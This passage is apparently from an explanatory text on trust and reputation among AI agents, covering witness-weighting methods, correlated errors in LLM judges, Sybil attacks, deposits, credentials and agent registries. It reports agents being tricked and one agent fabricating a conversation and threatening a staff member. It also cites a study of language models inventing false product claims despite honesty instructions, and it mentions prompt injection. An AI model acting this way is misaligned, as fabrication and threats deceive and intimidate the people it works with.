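Deception remained a problem in 2026. AI Engineer (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 running a café in Stockholm, and that Andon Labs found it ordered too much and was easy to fool. Profits improved modestly after a GPT model took over. The customer-account tests by Basta and colleagues gave more encouraging results for most models.

### Wrongly suspecting honest people

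An agent that responds to these tricks by distrusting everyone will also reject true claims. Claudius and Seymour agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, but dropped it after an employee warned them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. Like the fake newsroom rule, the warning was an unsupported claim in a chat, but it was true. An agent could have told the two claims apart by looking up the law and asking its principal about the newsroom rule.

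Claudius also suspected people without good reason. In the first phase, it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius became hostile and threatened to find another firm to restock the shop. In the second phase, when an employee reported seeing people take goods without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand money, although it had no way of knowing who they were.

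An agent screening for fraud can easily suspect more honest people than dishonest ones. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 refund requests, of which 20 are dishonest. Its agent spots 90 per cent of the dishonest requests but also wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the honest ones. If it refuses every request it suspects, it will turn away 18 dishonest customers and 49 honest ones, so nearly three in four of the people it refuses are honest.

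The shop could still profit from this. It keeps $3,350 in refunds, and if each of the 49 honest customers it refuses would have brought in $30 of future profit, it loses only $1,470. That gain comes at the expense of the honest customers. An agent that counts only its principal's money will therefore suspect too many people, so it needs a separate duty to be fair. The harm grows if many shops use the same model, because the same honest people may be refused everywhere. Anthropic raises a similar concern about agents built on similar models going wrong for similar reasons.

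Believing a false claim of authority can cost far more than paying one false refund. The fake newsroom rule made every item in the machine free at once. An agent can take most customers at their word when only a bag of crisps is at stake, but it should confirm any instruction that changes prices, payment details or who is in charge. If it asks everyone for the same confirmation, including its real manager, it doesn't have to accuse anybody of lying.

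## Combining other agents' reports into a reputation

An agent has never dealt with most of the agents it meets, so it can't judge them from its own experience. Other agents may have dealt with them and can report what happened. An agent that supplies such a report is called a witness, and an estimate of reliability built from witnesses' reports is called a reputation.

Suppose a fourth bidder, Dogwood, offers to clean the retailer's database. The purchasing agent has never hired it, but two other shops have. The bookshop's agent reports six good jobs and four bad ones, and the shoe shop's agent reports 95 good and five bad.

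### Adding up the reports

The beta reputation system adds up the good and bad outcomes that all the witnesses report and puts the totals into the Beta formula, as if the agent had observed them itself. Dogwood's 101 good jobs and nine bad ones give 102/112, or 0.91. The shoe shop's report accounts for 100 of the 110 jobs, so it largely determines the score, and the formula doesn't stop a witness from inventing a larger number.

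Jøsang and Ismail therefore suggest discounting each report according to the witness's own reputation. If a witness has r good and s bad outcomes to its name and reports g good and b bad ones about someone else, the good ones count as

discounted g = 2rg / [(s + 2)(g + b + 2) + 2r]

and the bad ones as the same expression with b in place of g on top. Suppose a witness with eight good deals and no bad ones reports nine good jobs and one bad. Its report then counts as 3.6 good jobs and 0.4 bad. A witness with no record counts for nothing. The weakness is that a shop may pay its bills on time and still write careless or biased reports.

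### Discounting a witness by its past accuracy

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) proposes judging witnesses by how well their earlier reports matched what happened next. An agent using this method first calculates the probability that the counterpart's true success rate is close to the agent's own estimate, and asks witnesses only if that probability is too low.

For each report, the agent then estimates ρ, the probability that the witness is accurate. It divides success rates into five bands, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, and finds the band that the report falls into. It looks up its own dealings with counterparts that this witness had previously placed in the same band. The successes and failures in those dealings define a Beta curve, and ρ is the share of the area under the curve that falls within the band.

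Finally, the agent moves the report towards the uniform prior, which represents knowing nothing. It does this separately for the mean and the standard deviation of the curve that the report implies:

adjusted value = uniform value + ρ × (reported value − uniform value)

The uniform prior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The agent converts the adjusted values back into numbers of good and bad jobs, then adds up the reports as before.

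Suppose the purchasing agent has had 20 dealings after reports like the bookshop's and 20 after reports like the shoe shop's.

| Witness | Report on Dogwood | Successes after similar reports | ρ | Report counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop's agent | 6 good, 4 bad | 10 of 20 | 0.65 | 2.2 good, 1.6 bad |
| Shoe shop's agent | 95 good, 5 bad | 12 of 20 | 0.01 | 0.05 good, 0.03 bad |

Dogwood's reputation falls from 0.91 to 0.56. The shoe shop's hundred jobs now count for less than a tenth of one job, because bidders it had praised this highly succeeded only 60 per cent of the time. Even the bookshop's ten jobs count for about four, because 20 dealings are too few to establish that a witness is accurate.

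The method throws away some useful information. If bidders that the shoe shop praises succeed 12 times in 20, its praise of Dogwood suggests a success rate of about 0.59. The purchasing agent could correct for the shop's exaggeration, as it can for a bidder's own overconfident claims.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 witnesses. Lying witnesses reversed their reports, so a success rate of 0.9 became 0.1. The rival method was a version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average. When some or all witnesses lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as its rival and improved with experience, which the rival could not do. When every witness lied, both methods did worse than assuming a success rate of 0.5 for every provider. When all the witnesses were honest but imprecise, the rival was slightly more accurate at first, probably because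 the witnesses' errors cancelled out.

Ignoring unusual reports works only if most witnesses are honest. If a bidder has never had a customer, the only agents reporting on it may be those with a reason to lie. An agent can instead learn which witnesses to ignore, but this takes time. When half the witnesses lied and the agent had only ten past interactions with each, adding their reports to its own experience made its estimates worse. With 20 past interactions, the reports no longer had this effect.

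### Mixing several kinds of evidence

Adding up honest reports gives the right answer only if the counterpart treats all its customers alike and the witnesses judge success the same way the agent does. A supplier that saves its best staff for large clients breaks the first condition. An agent's own dealings with it are then better evidence than other customers' reports, even honest ones.

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, took this into account in a system called FIRE. It combines four sources, each with an adjustable weight:

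- the agent's own dealings with the counterpart (2)
- rules about roles, such as trusting agents with the same owner (2)
- witnesses' ratings (1)
- references from past customers that the counterpart itself supplies (0.5)

Ratings run from −1 to 1, and in the tests a rating lost half its weight every five rounds. Each source yields an average rating and a reliability between 0 and 1. With the default settings, the reliability is

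(1 − 2^(−W)) × (1 − D/2)

where W is the total weight of the ratings and D is their average distance from the mean. More ratings raise the reliability, and disagreement lowers it. The final score is an average over the sources, each weighted by its own weight times its reliability.

Suppose the purchasing agent has given a bidder one rating of 0.2, witnesses have given it three ratings of 0.6, and the bidder supplies five references of 1. All the ratings are new, and no role rule applies. The reliabilities of the agent's own rating, the witness ratings and the references are 0.5, 0.88 and 0.97, so their weights are 1, 0.88 and 0.48, and the overall score is 0.51. Ten more references of 1 would raise the score by less than 0.01.

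In simulations, customers gained or lost up to 10 units on each deal, depending on the provider. By their fifth deal, customers using FIRE gained 5.1 units on average. Those using SPORAS, a central rating service that doesn't separate a customer's own experience from other people's, gained 3.5. References made the greatest difference early on. By the eighth deal, customers with references gained 5.9 units, while those relying only on their own experience and witnesses gained 1.8.

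The simulated agents never lied, however, so these results show how useful the sources are when everyone is honest. Huynh and colleagues give references the lowest weight because they expect counterparts to present only their best ones. Five glowing references mean much less from a bidder that has done 500 jobs than from one that has done six.

### Weighing witnesses by their standing in a network

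TRAVOS requires some history with each witness, which an agent new to a market doesn't have. EigenTrust avoids this requirement by calculating every agent's reputation together. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks in which some peers (members of the network) sent out fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003).

Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, and replaces negative results with zero. It divides these numbers by their total, so that the shares of trust it gives out add up to 1. Write cᵢⱼ for the share that peer i gives to peer j. The network then repeats this update until the numbers stop changing:

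new trust in j = (1 − a) × Σᵢ (cᵢⱼ × trust in i) + a × pⱼ

The sum weights each peer's opinion by how much others trust that peer. The last term returns a fixed fraction a of all trust to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and pⱼ is peer j's share of that fraction. The output is one number per peer, and the numbers add up to 1. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the numbers settled in fewer than ten rounds.

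The last term limits what a group can gain by praising its own members. Suppose P is pre-trusted and gives 90 per cent of its trust to Q, an honest peer, and 10 per cent to X, which once sent it a good file. Q gives all its trust to P, while X and Y give all of theirs to each other. With a set to 0.2, P ends up with 0.47 of the trust, Q with 0.34, X with 0.10 and Y with 0.08. Without the last term, X and Y would eventually hold all the trust, because trust would keep flowing to them from P and never leave.

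In simulations where 40 per cent of peers formed such a group, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake when peers picked sources at random. EigenTrust cut this to about 10 per cent, and honest users' mistakes alone accounted for 5 per cent.

The method assumes that a peer which sends good files also gives honest ratings. Some attackers exploited this by sending only genuine files and using the standing they gained to vouch for others that sent fakes. Together they could spread about 5,000 fakes with 400 genuine uploads, while attackers that each sent a mixture needed more than 1,000 genuine uploads to spread as many. Kamvar and colleagues also concede that EigenTrust would not stop a peer that sends one infected file in every hundred. Cedar, which destroys the records in one job out of fifty, would probably earn a high standing too.

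### When witnesses make the same mistakes

All these methods treat witnesses as independent. Jøsang and Ismail warn against counting the same feedback twice, which can easily happen when agents repeat what they have heard. If nine agents pass on the bookshop's complaint about Dogwood, the purchasing agent receives ten reports but has evidence from only one customer.

Witnesses built on similar models cause a subtler problem because they may misjudge work in the same way. *SynthAVE*, which used language models to check product data for online shops, gives a formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth:

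effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between their errors. Every vote counts in full when r = 0, and the whole panel counts as one vote when r = 1. For values of r in between, the result cannot exceed 1/r, however large the panel.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At a correlation of 0.53, ten reports are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Exact copies with the same instructions would probably be more correlated, and at 0.9 their ten reports would be equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

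Suppose an agent starts with even odds that Dogwood is reliable, and each independent favourable report doubles those odds. Ten independent reports would raise the probability to 99.9 per cent. If the ten reports provide only as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, the probability rises to roughly 77 per cent.

Other panels show similar losses. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth only 2.2 independent votes. They were all wrong together on 5.1 per cent of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and none of model family, prompt style or training seed was enough to explain their shared errors.

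Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. So as models improve, their remaining mistakes may overlap more.

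*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so the three together count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

Pooling can still help. SynthAVE's panel did better than any of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

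A witness may also miss the same errors as the bidder. Kim and colleagues had some models mark other models' answers, and found that each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Markers accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. If Dogwood and its customers' agents run on the same model, they may all overlook the same bad merges.

These studies measured errors of judgement, but some reports require very little judgement. If ten copies of one model each read a different server's log and report whether the connection dropped, they provide close to ten separate observations. The purchasing agent should therefore ask witnesses for facts that a simple check can establish. When it needs their opinion of the work, it should count copies of one model as little more than one witness.

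### Reputation among language model agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reputations keep language model agents honest with each other. In the paper's system, RepuNet, an agent writes a short verdict on each partner after they meet, with a score from −1 to 1. It also decides whether to stay in contact with the partner and whether to gossip about it. An agent that hears gossip rates its credibility, considering the gossiper's reputation and the amount of past gossip it found unbelievable. The language model makes all these decisions without a formula.

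The main experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini and repeated each of three scenarios five times. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, it got 0 and the other got 5. In the second scenario, agents chose whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving scheme that benefited everyone. In the third, an investor gave money to a partner, the money doubled, and the partner could share it as agreed or keep more than agreed. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

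| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Both cooperated 95 per cent of the time with RepuNet. Without it, Qwen3 Plus cooperated 10 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25 per cent.

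The large effect on cooperation does not show that the agents judged each other accurately. RepuNet also has each agent assess its own reputation in writing, so some agents may have behaved better because the system kept reminding them of their reputations. Gossip probably added little because 20 agents who meet repeatedly soon learn about each other directly. A purchasing agent choosing among strangers has no direct experience of them, so it would depend much more on other agents' reports.

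About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip, but most of the praise may have been deserved, since 85 per cent of the agents were taking part by the end. Agents also gossiped more often about those with better reputations. If agents in real markets do the same, the purchasing agent may hear little about the bidders it most needs to avoid, so it shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as a good sign.

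### What a single score hides

A score doesn't show how many observations went into it, so a Beta estimate of 0.90 may rest on eight jobs or on 98. EigenTrust scores are also only relative, so two peers with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre. A peer may also give the same zero to a peer that cheated it and to a peer it has never met.

A score also doesn't show which task the agent was rated on. Huynh and colleagues give the example of two news services, one always accurate but sometimes late, the other always first but sometimes wrong. Neither is better for every customer, so FIRE keeps separate ratings for attributes such as honesty and work quality. RepuNet likewise records the role and scenario with each reputation. A score also omits the size of past deals, so an agent with a good score could still be dealing honestly on small jobs until it gets the chance to cheat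 on a large one.

A score also doesn't separate failures of skill from failures of honesty. Suppose the bookshop's agent checks only Birch's merges and reports 20 good jobs out of 20, while the shoe shop's agent audits the bills and reports four good jobs out of 20. Both are telling the truth, but adding up their reports gives 0.60, which is too low for Birch's merges and too high for its billing. TRAVOS could make this worse. If the purchasing agent also checks only merges, it will find that bidders the shoe shop's agent criticises usually do well, and will learn to ignore the only witness that audits bills.

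The purchasing agent can avoid this by asking witnesses for separate counts of each kind of outcome. Birch then scores 0.95 for merging and 0.23 for billing.

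## False identities, fake reviews and credentials

Keeping separate counts for merging and billing helps only if the reports come from real customers. Birch's billing score of 0.23 is based on four honest bills out of 20. If Birch opens 100 accounts under invented names and each reports an honest bill, the score rises to 105/122, or 0.86. This is called a Sybil attack, in which one actor pretends to be many.

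### How to fake a reputation

An agent can also use invented customers to file false complaints against a rival. Suppose another bidder has sent 95 honest bills and five wrong ones, for a score of 0.94. A hundred false complaints would cut its score to 96/202, or 0.48, and Birch would then look more honest.

Paid praise is harder to spot because it comes from real customers. A seller can offer money for a good review, or for silence. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention a seller who, after a purchase went wrong, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the item had cost and asked them not to leave a negative comment. Users of the auction site eBay also apparently held back complaints for fear that the other side would complain about them in return. Checking that the reviewer exists and bought something doesn't expose any of this, because both are true.

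Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. A bidder with no record scores 0.5 under the uniform prior, so Birch could more than double its honest score of 0.23 by changing its name. Any bidder that scores less than a newcomer can raise its score the same way. Whitewashing also makes cheats a larger share of new names than of new bidders. Suppose 90 honest bidders and 10 cheats join a market. If each honest bidder registers once and each cheat registers five times, cheats hold 50 of the 140 new names, or 36 per cent, although they are 10 per cent of the bidders.

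An agent can deal honestly on small jobs until it is able to cheat on a large one. It needs no false names or false reports to do this, and every review its clients read may be true. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, call this strategy reputation milking.

### Why newcomers pay

Distrusting newcomers is an obvious response to whitewashing, but it is unfair to the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick asked whether a market could avoid this distrust when new names are free.

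In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name at no cost.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had recently cheated without cause, and nobody would gain by cheating. When new names are free, a player can cheat, earn a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. The group could threaten to stop all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter rational players, but a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everybody, and in a large market somebody makes a mistake almost every round.

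A more robust rule requires newcomers to cooperate with established players, even though the established players will often cheat them. Anyone who drops a name has to go through this again, so keeping a good name is worth more than cheating once. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the newcomer ends up 2 points worse off than if both had cooperated and the established player ends up 1 point better off, for a net loss of 1 point.

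Under this rule, the average payoff per round is about

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 when names are permanent. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is 0.95. Over a whole stay in the market, each player loses about half of what one cooperative deal pays. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large market where mistakes are rare but never absent. Honest newcomers have to bear some cost as long as new names are free.

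Real markets impose these dues on newcomers in various ways. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to established buyers at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the one without a reputation had to send a card first. A new database cleaner might have to accept a lower price or wait for payment until the client has checked the work.

An entry fee has the same effect on incentives, and it wastes nothing because somebody receives the money. But a fee large enough to keep a rich player honest will exclude a poor one if the rich player minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much.

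Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is for an intermediary to give each person one free name per market, which the person can't replace. Other players distrust anyone who doesn't use one. A blind signature lets the intermediary certify the name without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. People then stay anonymous but can't discard their records. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue the name to the owner, since an owner can copy a program. It would still need a way to tell when several companies have the same owner.

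### When cheating pays

Even an agent that can't return for free may decide that cheating is worth the cost of starting again. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice with the following quantities:

- v is the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in one period.
- θ is the share of v that the agent can take by cheating.
- f is the agent's fee for honest work, as a share of v.
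- κS is the deposit, or stake, that the agent must put down, also as a share of v. It loses the deposit if it cheats.
- a is the cost of tying up each dollar of the deposit for one period, such as lost interest.
- κR is the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating.

In the current period, cheating brings the agent (θ − κS)v − κR. Honest work brings it fv − aκSv, minus the cost of doing the job well. Leaving out that last cost and subtracting one from the other shows that cheating pays at once if

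[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0

Honest effort costs something, so including it would only make cheating more attractive.

Suppose an agent can take half of what it handles, charges 5 per cent and handles one unit of business, so that θ = 0.5, f = 0.05 and v = 1. Without a deposit, it gains 0.45 by cheating, before re-entry costs. If a = 0.05, a deposit of 0.4 reduces that gain by 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, to 0.07. A deposit of about 0.47 would remove the gain.

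This assumes that a cheat always loses its deposit. If auditors caught only half of all cheats, the same deposit of 0.4 would leave an average gain of 0.27.

The comparison also covers only one period, so it leaves out the income an honest agent would earn later. In the model, v rises with the agent's score and with the length of the record behind it. A better reputation therefore brings more future fees, which the agent would lose by cheating, but it also increases what the agent could gain by cheating today.

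Which effect is larger depends on how much the agent values future income. Let β be what a dollar next period is worth to the agent now. An honest agent whose business stays at v expects fees worth fv/(1 − β) in total. The table uses the same θ and f, no deposit and a re-entry cost of 0.05. It ignores the cost of effort and assumes that a cheat rebuilds its reputation so slowly that its later income is negligible.

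| Value of future income (β) | Business (v) | Total from honesty | Total from cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Honesty |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | Honesty |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.00 | Honesty |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | Cheating |

The one-period formula would predict cheating in both rows where v = 1. Once future fees count, the patient agent stays honest, and its incentive to do so grows with its reputation. The impatient agent is honest while it is little known and cheats when it becomes popular, as in reputation milking. With these numbers and no deposit, the dividing line is β = 0.9. An agent has a lower β if it seldom gets customers or if its owner plans to leave the market soon.

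When Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations if the cheat had to start again under a new name than if it could keep its old name with a lower score. A long record with one bad mark still attracts customers. A new name therefore suits Birch, whose billing record is already poor, but a bidder with a long good record would lose most of its business by taking one.

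Deposits also make each extra job less profitable, so in the model an honest agent puts less effort into quality as the required deposit rises. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend setting the deposit no higher than needed to prevent cheating. These results are theoretical, and nobody has yet measured θ or β for real agents.

### Penalties based on complaints

Someone has to establish that an agent cheated before its deposit can be taken away. An online marketplace often can't do this because it doesn't know, for example, whether a jacket is waterproof. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that uses only customers' complaints.

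They first measured how often language models lie when writing product listings. Their simulated market used the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each model saw some of a product's true features, along with rival listings, and wrote its own listing. Under pressure to compete, 63 to 80 per cent of the features the models added were false, despite instructions to be honest. Rewording the instructions didn't reliably help. A warning describing the penalty for lying had the most effect, but only on GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When told to win at all costs, those two still invented 48 and 43 per cent of what they added. All four models in the study were at least a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.

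After each round of sales, the marketplace lowers a seller's reputation by

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of buyers who complain. The marketplace does not penalize complaint rates up to τ. c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ sets how much more severe it is for highly rated sellers.

In the simulation, 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and the complaint limit, τ, was 7.5 per cent, so an honest seller normally lost nothing. The researchers set λ to 3.6 because they assumed that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less, which makes a buyer misled by a seller with the lowest rating 4.6 times as likely to complain as one misled by a seller with the highest. If two sellers both have complaint rates of 17.5 per cent, 10 points over the limit, a seller with a reputation of 0.2 loses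 0.17c and one with a reputation of 0.9 loses 0.42c.

Yang and colleagues compared this rule with five other penalties. It gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96 per cent under the beta reputation system and 91 per cent under a flat penalty with no forgiveness.

But the penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when each fall in reputation also came with a short note suggesting that they reconsider their recent changes. When the models kept this lesson in memory, false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A marketplace can't add such a note to an agent that somebody else runs, but it can still protect buyers, because a lower reputation reduces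 a lying seller's sales.

The rule worked fairly well against sellers that tried to exploit its forgiveness. Models told to lie just enough to escape the penalty misjudged the limit and lost their reputations. A seller that calculated the limit perfectly would have misled about 2 per cent of buyers.

Slander is a more serious weakness. Suppose an honest shop has 1,000 buyers, 50 of whom complain by mistake. A rival makes 50 purchases under false names and complains about every one. The complaint rate rises from 5 per cent to 100/1,050, or 9.5 per cent, and the shop starts to lose reputation. Because the penalty grows with r, the attack does the most damage to honest shops with the best ratings. Yang and colleagues didn't test sellers that conspire with each other.

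### Six grounds for trust

An agent can judge another agent by more than complaints and deposits. Hu and Rong compared the standards that companies and developers proposed in 2025 for dealings between agents, and found six grounds for trust across those standards.

| Ground | What the judging agent goes by | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The counterpart's description of itself | Whether the description is true |
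| Brief | A credential, usually signed by a third party | Whether the issuer checked properly, and whether the facts have changed since |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what the counterpart did | Whether doing it was wise or honest |
| Stake | A deposit that the counterpart can lose | Whether anyone will detect a breach, and whether the deposit exceeds the gain |
| Reputation | Other parties' reports | Whether the reports are genuine, and whether the conduct will continue |
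| Constraint | Technical limits on what the counterpart can do | Whether the limits hold, and what harm is possible within them |

Cedar, the skilled bidder that works on live databases without a backup, shows why the grounds aren't interchangeable. It could describe its skills truthfully, hold a certificate in database work, prove which commands it ran and have forty-nine satisfied clients. None of this would stop it from destroying the retailer's records on its fiftieth job. A $20,000 deposit would make its owner pay for the loss. Only a constraint, such as giving Cedar a copy of the database to work on, would keep the records safe.

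Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground for trust is enough. They would require proofs and deposits for actions that could do serious harm, and use reputation to rank candidates but never to waive a safeguard. They base this on an analysis of the designs and ran no experiments. They are particularly persuasive in arguing that language models add new ways for a good record to mislead. An agent with an excellent reputation may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, an attack called prompt injection.

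### What a credential proves

Google's A2A protocol, a standard for messages between agents, has each agent publish an agent card, a small file that lists the agent's name, skills and contact details. Other agents need the card to find a suitable partner, but nobody has to check whether it is accurate. Alder, the honest but weak bidder, could unintentionally exaggerate its skill on its card, since language models tend to overestimate their own abilities.

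A digital signature on the card shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the text and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the text is true, because Birch can also sign a false card.

An agent can use an identity service to find out who holds the key. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft standard that links an agent's key to a web domain. Other agents can then check that the identity belongs to the domain, the registration is current and the first agent holds the key. This protects the retailer from an agent posing as its regular supplier. It does little against whitewashing, because Birch can buy another domain for a few dollars.

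Signatures can also prove authority. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, PayPal and others, a buying agent presents a signed mandate that records what its user authorised, such as a spending limit. A seller can be fairly sure the user agreed to the purchase, though not that the agent chose sensibly. A similar check would have helped the office shop's agents when a reporter showed them forged board minutes, because the reporter couldn't have signed the minutes with the board's key.

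Hardware attestation gives evidence about which program an agent is running. Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a fingerprint of the code running inside it. A client compares this with the fingerprint of the program it expects. If the fingerprint also covers the language model, the check would expose a secret switch to a cheaper model. But many agents use models hosted by an outside provider. For them, attestation may prove only that the right program is sending requests to the provider, which could still swap the model.

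Attestation also can't show that a program is safe to use. Cedar could prove that it was running its usual code, but that code makes no backup. Hu and Rong add that the hardware can have flaws, and that an agent may choose to prove only the actions that make it look good.

A deposit proves that somebody has put money at risk, but it doesn't deter a saboteur that cares more about causing damage than losing the money. Large deposits, like large entry fees, also favour rich owners.

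### Agent registries in practice

Since January 2026, agents have been able to use public registries that combine several of these grounds. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for them on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record that many computers maintain together and no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent without permission. The standard has three parts:

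- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to its card. An entry proves who controls the number, but not that the agent works or who owns it.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings from other users. An entry proves that a certain account posted a certain rating, but not that the account was ever a customer.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by repeating the task or by hardware attestation. What an entry proves depends on the check.

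On the discussion thread for the *ERC-8004* standard, a developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover the language model it runs on. An agent could therefore change models and keep its ID number and ratings.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found that none of the three had a working Validation Registry, the part of the standard that could provide the strongest evidence.

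| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
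| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers looked for probable Sybils by tracing who had first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouping reviewers whose funds came from the same source. A company might fund accounts for many genuine users, so a shared source doesn't prove a shared owner. But the largest groups also behaved like automated programs, giving agent after agent the same scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had ever sent the kind of payment agents usually use, so most were probably not paying customers.

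The registry's one safeguard is that owners can't rate their own agents. An owner can get around it by opening another account.

Ratings are also easy to distort because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings that can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this but wouldn't stop an attacker from posting many of them. The median agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90, while an agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten, at a total cost of about 3 cents on Base.

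The flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points among Ethereum agents that also had other ratings, but lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. The low ratings could be slander or just careless automated scoring.

De Rossi and colleagues warn in their standard against averaging everyone's ratings, and expect each user to pick reviewers it trusts. Xiong and colleagues reply that the systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet. They didn't establish that the false ratings had cost anyone money. There was little to steal, since the median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in the payments they could trace.

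The registries have grown quickly since then. In October 2026, the data tracker ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations, 22 per cent of which had a readable card. It listed 703,467 distinct owners, but an owner on a blockchain is just an account, and one person can have thousands.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task, and that the registry limit the combined influence of reviewers funded from the same source. Requiring a payment would make fake praise more expensive, but perhaps not enough to deter it. Birch could hire itself from a second account and get its money back, less the marketplace's commission. At 5 per cent, a hundred fake $20 jobs would cost Birch $100, compared with 27 cents for a hundred ratings on Base today. The $100 would still be worth paying if the ratings won Birch a $5,000 contract to steal from.

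*AgentValve* (2026) describes a different defence, which limits the money at risk instead of trying to identify the fakes. Agents state how much credit they will risk on others they know, and new identities can't increase the total that honest agents have extended to a group. If honest agents have extended $50 to Birch and its fake identities, adding a thousand more fakes leaves the total at $50. A genuine newcomer that nobody knows also starts with no credit, so it still has to pay the dues that Friedman and Resnick described.

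## Deciding whether to rely, check, limit or refuse

The purchasing agent uses track records, reports and credentials to estimate the probability that a bidder will fail or cheat. The agent must then decide whether to rely on the bidder, check its work, limit what it can do or turn it away.

### When a check is worth its cost

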